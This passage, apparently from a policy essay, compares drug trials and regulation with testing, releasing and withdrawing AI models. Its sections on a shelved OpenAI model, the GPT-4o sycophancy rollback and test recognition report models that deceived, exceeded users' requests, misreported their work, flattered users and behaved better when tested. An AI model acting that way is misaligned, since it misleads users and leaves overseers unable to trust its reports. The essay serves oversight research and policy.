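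Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that it also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its permitted task and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

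The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable launch because of safety tests. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision, and it confirmed the result publicly only after a newspaper reported it. Shelving a model also does not end all exposure, because employees may still use it. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well.

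The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A sponsor whose drug fails in Phase II usually cannot offer an improved one two months later.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on the usual evaluations. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, and the small group who got the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and it decided to release the update.

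The new version praised poor ideas, encouraged people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted examples over the weekend. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI thought several training changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them.

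A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Suppose the old version gets a thumbs-up on 50% of rated answers and the new one on 51%. By the formula used earlier for rosiglitazone, OpenAI would need about 39,000 ratings in each group to detect the difference. One per cent of ChatGPT's users at the time was 5 million people, so OpenAI could easily have collected that many. But the result would have favoured the flattering model. Similarly, regulators approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar, without knowing its effect on the heart.

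OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it was common and easy to recognise. Afterwards it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when the ratings are good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test new versions early.

### What a limited release can measure

If a particular failure doesn't appear in a million logged conversations, the rule of three, derived in an earlier section, puts the upper limit on its rate at about 3 per million. At that limit, there could still be about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. A service with 500 million weekly users reaches a billion conversations in a week if each user has two.

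The upper limit assumes that the developer would recognise the failure in its logs. If its monitoring catches only half of the cases, the upper limit doubles to 6 per million, or 6,000 failures in a billion. Before April 2025, OpenAI's logs contained sycophantic answers, but the company was not routinely testing for them before a launch.

The number of people who had the conversations also matters. Suppose 20,000 people have 50 conversations each, and the failure happens only to users with a certain vulnerability, such as a tendency to delusions. The million conversations then amount to a sample of 20,000. If the failure happens to none of these people, it could still affect up to 3 in 20,000 users, or 75,000 out of 500 million.

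Selected customers are a poor sample for measuring misuse. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners partly because it trusted them, so they had little reason to attack anyone with Mythos Preview. Their work could show how well the model finds flaws and whether a vetted company can keep it secure, but not how often criminals would succeed in misusing it. Similarly, a drug trial cannot show the risk to the kinds of patients it excludes.

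Developers try to fill this gap by paying people to attack the safeguards. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of requests, and found none. If we treat each hour as a separate attempt, the upper limit is 3 successes per 1,000 hours. A thousand equally skilled attackers who each spent ten hours could still find up to 30. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not rule such techniques out, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic aimed to make finding one so slow and expensive that it could catch attackers first.

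Late harms are as difficult for AI developers as for drug companies. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. If a model writes code with a hidden fault that causes damage a year later, neither the partners nor the testers will have seen the damage before Fable 5's release. Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, mainly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and then deletes nearly all of them. Deleting them protects users' privacy but makes delayed harms harder to trace.

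### Forecasting rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn about failures that have not yet happened in testing. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so every prompt has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Researchers can often calculate the probability of a specific answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text, so they can measure a one-in-a-billion risk without waiting for the answer to appear. Doctors cannot measure a healthy patient's chance of liver failure in this way.

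For most prompts the probability is negligible, but for a few it is much higher. With more users, it becomes more likely that someone will type one of these dangerous prompts. Jones and colleagues examined how the highest probability rises as the sample of prompts grows, and extended the trend using extreme value theory, the statistics that engineers also use to predict rare floods. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, the trend is roughly

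−ln(p) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ,

where researchers estimate c and k from the test prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and −ln(p) falls by a fifth each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecasts are then:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
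| 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 740 |

A developer that tested only 100 prompts would almost certainly see no harmful answers and might conclude that the model was safe. But the trend would show that a million prompts would probably include one far more dangerous than any in the test. Jones and colleagues tried the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and acting to gain power. With it, they could make useful forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

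The forecasts depend on real users typing the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but attackers deliberately search for unusual ones. Researchers must also decide in advance which behaviour to measure, so the method could have estimated how often GPT-4o would flatter people only if someone had thought to measure flattery.

OpenAI researchers have since tested new models by removing identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write the next reply (*Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, 2025). This makes the prompts realistic, and reading the replies can reveal problems that nobody had named beforehand. But the prompts come from people using an older model, and people may use a more capable one for different things.

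### A changing product

A drug's active ingredient stays the same throughout its trials, so results from Phase II still apply in Phase III. If a sponsor changed the molecule, it would generally have to start again. AI developers, by contrast, change their products between stages and after release. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 all appeared within eight months. The partners' experience with Mythos Preview provided little evidence about Fable 5's classifiers, which were new. The GPT-4o update reached hundreds of millions of people within days because they were already using the product.

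A million conversations without a failure are therefore evidence about the version people were using, and about the next version only to the extent that the two behave alike, which the developer has to test again. Developers can at least repair a model. Anthropic dealt with the Amazon technique in under three weeks, while nobody could have changed rofecoxib to stop it causing heart attacks.

### When a model recognises a test

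A drug acts the same way whether or not it is in a trial, but a language model can sometimes detect from a prompt that it is probably being tested, and may then behave better than it would with real users. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that the most capable models are getting harder to oversee.

Good test results are less convincing than bad ones because a model that behaves well in a test it has recognised might behave differently elsewhere. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly even though it may have recognised its tests, so its results were a strong reason not to release it. Drug researchers have a related problem, since patients' expectations can affect how they feel, and they deal with it by hiding who received the placebo. AI developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or replay real conversations as OpenAI did.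 A limited release avoids much of the problem because the users and their tasks are real, but it also allows the model to do real harm.

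## Which parts of drug regulation could transfer to AI

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean that a developer should need a regulator's permission before releasing a powerful model. But drug regulators also check companies' data, collect reports of harm, order studies after approval and take drugs off the market. A government could copy any of these parts without the others, and each needs different conditions to work.

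### A gate with a veto

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's power to require tests and its power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Because companies cannot sell a drug without trials, they pay for trials they would otherwise skip. The regulator can insist on good trials because it needs the results to make its decision. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make this possible for drugs and ask whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, met them in 2024.

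| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule that stays the same | A model that developers and customers keep changing |
| Identifiable firms | One sponsor answers for each drug | A few well-known developers, but many companies adapt their models |
| Measurable risks | Familiar harms with established tests | Many harms that nobody has measured, and perhaps some that nobody has imagined |
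| Observable testing | The regulator knows of each trial before it starts | Developers choose what to test and what to disclose |
| Observable development | Doctors and insurers rarely deal in unapproved drugs | Small projects are easy to hide, but large training runs need data centres that could report them |
| Enforceable rules | The regulator can punish a known seller | Developers may work in countries with looser rules |

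Identifying the product is harder for AI than for drugs. A drug regulator can combine evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. An AI developer's customers can retrain a model on their own examples, or connect it to software that lets it browse the web and run programs, and either change can make it more dangerous. The regulator then has to decide which changes create a new product, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about the others.

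Since the end of 2022, American law has let manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI submit a plan of future changes to the FDA along with the device. The plan describes what the company may change and how it will test each change. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This suits a program that reads X-rays and needs retraining for a new scanner. Such a plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose model, because developers often don't know what the next version will be able to do.

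Carpenter and Ezell think the difficulty of measuring AI's risks may be the most important obstacle. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so a regulator knows which blood tests to ask for and what a bad result can lead to. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. With AI, even the list may be incomplete. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, but testers mostly try what they can think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to financial regulators' failure, before the 2008 crisis, to include a severe enough fall in house prices in their stress tests.

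Approval at the point of release may also come too late. A drug shelved after failing its trials harms nobody, but a thief could copy the weights of a model that its developer has decided not to release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for some earlier steps, such as a very large training run.

Enforcing any of this would take a lot of people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks send them hundreds of figures every quarter. No government has close to that level of staffing or reporting for AI.

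Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval before AI systems are released. The American drug law of 1906 only let the government act against products already on sale, and the power to block a drug before sale came later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Lighter rules for AI, such as reporting duties, could similarly prepare for an approval requirement. Countries also might not compete to have the loosest rules, since European drug regulators started with lower standards than the FDA's and moved towards them. The weakness of this gradual approach, as they acknowledge, is that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from, so there might be no chance to learn from the first one.

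Since 2024, the conditions for gating model releases have improved for at least one kind of risk. Testers can now measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws, and developers have restricted models based on the results. A gate limited to hacking ability would be much easier to run than one based on a model's total effect on society.

### Base models or applications

A British and an American research institute disagree about where AI regulation should require approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Stein and Dunlop, draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares AI with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommends requiring approval for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on, because a fault in one can spread to every product that uses it. Developers would have to prove that the model was safe,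 with outside audits and perhaps a trial in realistic conditions. Uses in high-risk fields could need a second approval.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's approach fits applications better than base models. A regulator can check whether a program that screens for skin cancer is accurate and does more good than harm, because it knows what the program is for. Nobody can list everything that people might do with a base model. AI Now suggests that financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread between institutions, may be a better guide for base models. It still wants developers of base models to document them so that others can test what they build.

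AI Now also thinks policymakers pay too little attention to whether AI products work. Since 1962, drug companies have had to show that a drug has a benefit as well as that it is safe. Without evidence of benefit, a regulator can't judge whether a risk is worth taking. This requirement is another reason to start with applications, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against.

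AI Now seems to be right about most harms. But Mythos Preview could break into computers whatever product contained it, and reviewing only applications would have missed that. Regulators should probably review applications in fields such as medicine, and review base models only for a short list of abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting.

### Washington's retreat from a gate

The American government briefly considered a pre-release safety requirement for AI models in 2026. On 6 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which developers would release risky models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

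According to Tech Policy Press, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down the comment inside the administration. Officials rewrote the draft to forbid mandatory licensing, but the presidential adviser David Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might eventually become mandatory. The White House then postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May. President Trump was concerned that the policy could weaken America's lead in technology (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

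Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of the models' hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with it to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises a mandatory licence. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the government gained a test but no power to veto a release, so a developer can release the model whatever the result.

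Ten days later the government took Fable 5 offline through export controls instead. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. In the same statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

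After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Such a scale would help any future regulator, because the dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether the jailbreak revealed anything dangerous.

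### An industry-run regulator

Attention then shifted to an industry-run regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A Lawfare article proposed an AI version in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and in July the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said he wanted one operating by the end of the year.

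Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The proposed body would vet the safety of models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The SEC would oversee it because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a body (Fortune, 2026). Officials circulated a draft order, but it stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

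The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes an industry self-regulatory body as a middle option between free markets and direct government control. Such a body could hire people who understand the models and could update its rules quickly, but its members would be paying the people who judge them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that these bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA can bar a broker from the business, and an AI body would need a similar power to block releases for its reviews to act as a gate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* makes the general point that such design choices will decide whether the plan works.

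A public agency is instead vulnerable to pressure from the president. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court put every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the president's control, as Gadinis (2026) explains in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. A president could therefore dismiss the head of an AI regulator for blocking a favoured company's model, or for approving a rival's. Gadinis raises this objection to several plans, including Senator John Thune's proposal for an office that could block releases. The ruling also applies to the FDA, but outsiders can judge the FDA's decisions against decades of written standards and precedents, which an AI regulator would lack at first.

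On 6 October Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called for an AI approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), the idea came up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton had recently attended, and he came away slightly more hopeful, though only senators already concerned about AI attended. iFeng's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports Hinton's argument that a drug company does something like a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. Hinton guessed that there might be only a year or two before the situation became much worse. Carpenter and Ezell describe institutions that took decades to build, so if Hinton's guess is right, a government would have to start with a rough version.

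### Objections to a gate

The most practical objection to requiring similar approval for AI models is delay. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in less time than that, so regulators working at that pace would approve models their developer had already replaced. Meanwhile, hospitals and power companies would have gone without the best tool for finding flaws in their own software. White House advisers also said that Chinese developers would soon have similar models whatever American companies did.

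A thirty-day review avoids most of this delay, particularly if officials test the model while the developer is still testing it. Outside testers spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and a regulator could have worked alongside them. A short review could cover only a few dangers, though. It could show whether a model helps people break into computers, but not whether a year of daily use harms anyone.

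*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that pre-approval benefits the largest firms because they can afford lawyers and survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and developers of free software cannot. Supporters of pre-approval largely accept this. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users, and help in meeting them. AI Now agrees that the FDA's hurdles have held back competition among drug companies.

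A threshold can exempt small developers from regulation. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Few start-ups come near either figure. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, and as training becomes more efficient, a small company could build a model with the abilities that Mythos Preview had in April 2026 while staying below the computing threshold. A regulator would have to revise that threshold regularly or base it on what a model can do.

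The same critics argue that an approval system for AI would violate the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. Language models produce text, and American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. AI Now takes the problem seriously and suggests that requiring approval for sales might survive a court challenge where requiring it for marketing would not. The objection is strong against any regulator that judges a model's opinions, and fairly strong against a ban on publishing weights. It seems weaker against testing whether a commercial service will write working attack code for strangers. The courts have not settled the question, but a narrow approval requirement would have a better chance of surviving than a broad one.

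### Independent review of the evidence

An outside reviewer needs the original data, independence from the company and a way to act on the findings. The FDA has all three, and it uses individual patient records to run its own analyses. The disputes over Vioxx and rosiglitazone showed that how safe a drug appears can depend heavily on which deaths the company counts and when it stops counting them.

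AI developers let outsiders test their models, but the developers set the terms. Gadinis reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. In spring 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to unreleased models at four companies for a month.

METR's most detailed outside review, published on 20 October 2026, was of Anthropic's assessment of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do so much damage. It placed less weight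 on Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that outside review adds something to what a company publishes, and Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see the examples and publish a critical verdict.

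However, the review described the situation in July, and Anthropic didn't need METR's agreement to release more capable models in November. A drug company, by contrast, can't start selling a new drug until the FDA approves it. If limited ability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, each more capable model needs a new review.

A regulator's independence also depends on who funds it. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes compulsory fees from developers, and notes that Britain's civil aviation regulator has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. Drug companies already pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, and AI Now warns that this gives them influence, because the agency has to account to them for its budget. Gadinis prefers the model of the board that writes international accounting standards, which separated in 2001 from the profession that had created it. Its members became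 full-time employees of a foundation. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

Auditors need a standard of this kind before they can audit anything. California had registered outside inspectors for AI by September 2026, but Gadinis points out that they had no agreed standard to inspect against. Setting a standard was also easier in accounting, because everyone can agree on what a correct balance sheet contains, whereas experts do not yet agree on which test results would show that an AI model is safe.

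### Mandatory incident reports

Incident reporting is the part of drug regulation that AI law has copied most directly. California has required incident reports under SB 53 since January 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. The table compares these rules with the American rules for drugs on sale.

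| | Drugs in the United States | SB 53 in California | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The company that sells the drug | Developers of frontier models | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" |
| What they must report | Any reaction that is both serious and unexpected, even in one patient | Death or injury from stolen weights or from loss of control; harm on a catastrophic scale; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
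| How fast | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harms |

California's deadline matches the FDA's, but its definition of an incident is much narrower. Harm generally counts as catastrophic only if a single event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot persuaded a man to stop taking his heart medicine and he died, the developer would probably have no duty to tell California, because nobody stole the model, lost control of it or harmed dozens of people. A drug company that learned of one unexpected death would have to report it. European law is closer to the drug rules because it covers deaths that an AI system causes indirectly.

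SB 53 goes further than drug law by requiring developers to report certain kinds of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI companies to disclose theirs.

Drug reporting also depends on doctors, who see the patients and know which drugs they take. California lets the public report AI incidents, but no profession has the job of noticing when AI has hurt someone. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that professionals who use AI at work, such as doctors and teachers, should report harms, and that an ombudsman should take complaints. Even a few such reports could be useful, as they are for drugs.

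The public will also learn less from California's reports than from the FDA's. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. The FDA publishes reports daily, so outside researchers can search for patterns the agency has missed.

A company that hosts its own AI model knows how many people used it, on which days and for how long. This gives it an advantage over a drug regulator, whose spontaneous reports of side effects don't show how many people took the drug. But the company often can't see the harm. If a man stops taking his medicine on a chatbot's advice and has a heart attack, the company sees only that he stopped logging in, as thousands of bored users do. His doctor sees the heart attack but has no reason to ask about a chatbot.

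Even if every death were reported, individual reports would not reveal whether a chatbot had raised the suicide rate. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and they resemble the world's population, about 45,000 of them will die by suicide each year, or more than 800 a week, even if the chatbot has no effect. If it raised the rate by 5%, there would be roughly 43 extra deaths a week, and nobody could tell which ones they were. As with heart attacks and Vioxx, researchers would need to compare groups of people to detect the increase.

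Incident reports will therefore work best for sudden, unusual AI harms, such as a model breaking into a system it was told to leave alone. These reports contain much of the evidence needed to work out what happened, because the company has the logs.

### Studies after release

A required study needs a specific question, a deadline, and a penalty that costs more than the study. American fines for drug companies are too low to meet the last condition, and many required studies run late.

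The closest precedent for AI is in medicine, where the FDA already reviews devices that contain it. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined the public documents for 692 of these devices and found that only 9% included a plan to study the device after it went on sale. Some manufacturers may have had plans that the documents did not mention, and many of the devices do simple jobs. But a program that reads scans can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats different patients, and a test done before sale will not reveal that. If studies after release are this rare for products that the FDA regulates, developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to do them unless required to.

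Large AI companies could run such studies more easily than drug companies can. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether very long conversations with a chatbot contribute to severe mental illness. One person in 1,000 normally goes into hospital with such an illness each year, and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 1.5 in 1,000. By the formula used earlier for rosiglitazone, the study needs about 78,000 people in each group. A drug company would struggle to recruit that many. A chatbot company with 500 million users would need only about 1 in 3,200 of them to volunteer, and could then limit the length of conversations for a random half of the volunteers.

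The harm would again be hard to detect. The company would need the volunteers' permission to check their hospital records, and an outside group should probably do the checking. The model would also change several times during the year, so the results would apply more to a feature, such as unlimited conversation length, than to any one version. A regulator should attach the requirement to the company and the feature. Otherwise the company could end its obligation by retiring the model, much as the maker of Aduhelm ended the follow-up trial when it abandoned the drug.

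AI Now says the FDA loses much of its power once a drug is on sale, because companies have the most reason to cooperate while they are waiting for approval. An AI regulator that couldn't block a release would never have that leverage. It would depend on fines, which AI Now says large technology companies budget for. One solution is to make early release conditional on the study, as the FDA can now do with accelerated approval. A developer could offer a new feature to a limited number of people, then open it to everyone once enough volunteers had joined the study.

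### Withdrawal

To withdraw a product, a regulator needs legal authority, a way to reach every copy, and some assurance that users can manage without it. Most of the trouble with Fable 5 concerned legal authority, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what evidence would justify a withdrawal or how the company could respond. Stopping the hosted model was technically simple. Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access.

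The FDA's clinical hold would be a better model for a case like Fable 5's than the long procedure for withdrawing a drug, because officials can impose a hold at once but must then explain it in writing. A similar rule for AI would have let the government act just as fast but required it to give written reasons. The government also restored access in steps, first letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to Bove. A regulator could plan for partial access like this, as the FDA does when it lets some patients stay on a drug during a hold.

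None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants governments to be able to make developers and hosting sites, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, suspend a harmful model. This would slow its spread but not remove copies people had already downloaded. When the company Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, other users put up a copy on the same site. In 1937 the FDA's inspectors recovered nearly all of the Elixir Sulfanilamide, and any bottles they missed would eventually have run out, whereas a model file can be used indefinitely.

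A regulator should be more careful about approving the release of a model's weights than about approving a hosted model. Suppose a model causes ten serious injuries a month and it takes three months to discover this. If the developer hosts the model and then switches it off, 30 people have been hurt. If people keep running published copies for three years, the total is 360. To keep the expected harm the same, the regulator could approve the weights only if the monthly risk were one-twelfth as high. This calculation leaves out the benefits of publishing weights, which let outside researchers study the model and ensure that nobody can take it away from its users. But a regulator can't withdraw published weights as it can a drug, so it has to rely on testing before release.

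Withdrawing even a hosted model causes problems for people who have come to rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some had grown attached to its manner, and others had built their work around it. Companies that build products on a model also have difficulty switching, because their software may fail or behave differently with another one. The more people depend on a model, the more reluctant a regulator will be to withdraw it, even though their attachment could be part of the harm.

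Drug regulators have limited the disruption of withdrawing a drug by treating new and existing users differently. When the FDA restricted rosiglitazone, it let patients already taking the drug continue. An AI regulator could likewise close a model to new users first, give existing users a deadline to switch, and require the developer to keep an older model available as a substitute. When Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had something to switch to. Gradual withdrawal is reasonable if the danger is mainly to the users themselves and builds up slowly. If criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, the regulator has to withdraw it immediately and accept the disruption.

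## What depends on a bounded, enrolled population

The participants in a drug trial form a bounded population. The investigators know who they are, and with most drugs the trial puts nobody else at risk. Many AI harms are not limited to a known group. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, patients suffer although they never used the model. They are bystanders, people whom an experiment puts at risk without enrolling them.

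The table sets out what enrolment makes possible and what becomes of it when the people at risk are bystanders.

| What enrolment allows | In a drug trial | For bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Each person hears about the risks and can refuse | Nobody asks them, and often nobody could find them all |
| Excluding vulnerable people | Entry criteria keep out, say, people with kidney disease | Anyone may be at risk, whatever their health |
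| Follow-up | Staff examine participants on set dates | Harm comes to light only if someone connects it with the product |
| A denominator | Staff know how many people took the drug | Researchers can count the users but must guess how many others were at risk |
| A control group | Chance decides who gets the drug | The control group may be at risk too |
| The right to leave | A participant can stop at any time | Nobody can stop using a product they never used |
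| Compensation | The sponsor knows whom to treat or pay | Injured people must first discover what harmed them |

Bystanders can neither consent nor withdraw. Researchers can partly replace some of the other protections of enrolment, for example by searching health records or comparing whole towns, though the results are usually weaker than those of a trial. Enrolment doesn't guarantee compensation either. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, calls for it, but American rules only require investigators to tell volunteers whether any is available. A sponsor can also discard most of these protections even when only users are at risk, as Merrell did when it handed out thalidomide without a list of patients.

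### Van de Poel's alternative to consent

In a textbook first published in 1983, Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as a social experiment and argued that, like a medical experiment, it needs the informed consent of the people it affects. For cases where nobody can identify all of those people, the two proposed spreading the relevant information widely and letting a group of similar people consent on everyone's behalf.

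The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, agrees that a new technology is an experiment on society but thinks individual consent is the wrong test, because many technological risks are collective. One person can decide whether to use a sunscreen containing nanoparticles, but a whole town shares the risk that a chemical plant will explode. Requiring every resident's consent would give each of them a veto, however much the others stood to gain. If 10,000 people live near the plant and each is 99.9% likely to agree, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Asking a representative group instead doesn't solve this. If the group has to be unanimous, each member still has a veto, and if a majority is enough, van de Poel doubts that the result still counts as consent.

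Consent also requires information that may not exist. Van de Poel thinks this is less of a problem in medicine, where researchers usually know the possible effects of a treatment even if they don't know how likely each one is. But medical researchers can also be surprised, as TeGenero was by what happened to the London volunteers in 2006. Unlike bystanders, though, those men knew they were the first people to take the drug and could have refused.

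Van de Poel started from the principles behind medical research ethics, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. He examined how three codes for research on people apply these principles, and rewrote the requirements as 16 conditions for new technologies. The conditions replace individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimised body. The people exposed to the experiment should receive information, have some influence over how it proceeds and when it stops, and be able to withdraw. The experiment should exclude vulnerable people, or else give them extra protection or a particular benefit. It should also distribute hazards and benefits fairly across society.

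Several of the other conditions concern staged exposure. The people in charge should first learn what they can by other reasonable means, such as laboratory tests. They should contain the risks as far as reasonably possible, scale up deliberately and watch for harm as they go. They must be willing and able to change or stop the experiment. Harm should be reversible, and where it isn't, victims should receive compensation.

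Scaling up in steps limits damage only if harm appears before the next step and it is still possible to go back. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know its effects, and that by the time they do, they may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel therefore wants to avoid "lock-in", where alternatives have disappeared or switching has become too hard. Lock-in can happen quickly with AI. GPT-4o was little more than a year old when its users' complaints led OpenAI to bring it back.

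Van de Poel regards the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist. He leaves open which body should approve an experiment and how large a majority it needs.

### An unwilling minority

Van de Poel acknowledges that collective approval could let a majority sacrifice a few people for the common good, and he relies on his other conditions to prevent it. The right to withdraw helps much less against a collective risk than with a product people choose to use, because the neighbours of a chemical plant can withdraw only by moving house.

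There is a good argument that the neighbours have no right to a veto. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, points out that anyone who drives imposes a tiny risk of death on each pedestrian without asking. But if the driver stays at home in an upstairs flat instead, that very slightly raises the risk that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour could both refuse, the driver would have no permissible option. Communities settle such matters by law, and Steel argues that researchers who obey the law of a legitimate state already have the community's permission.

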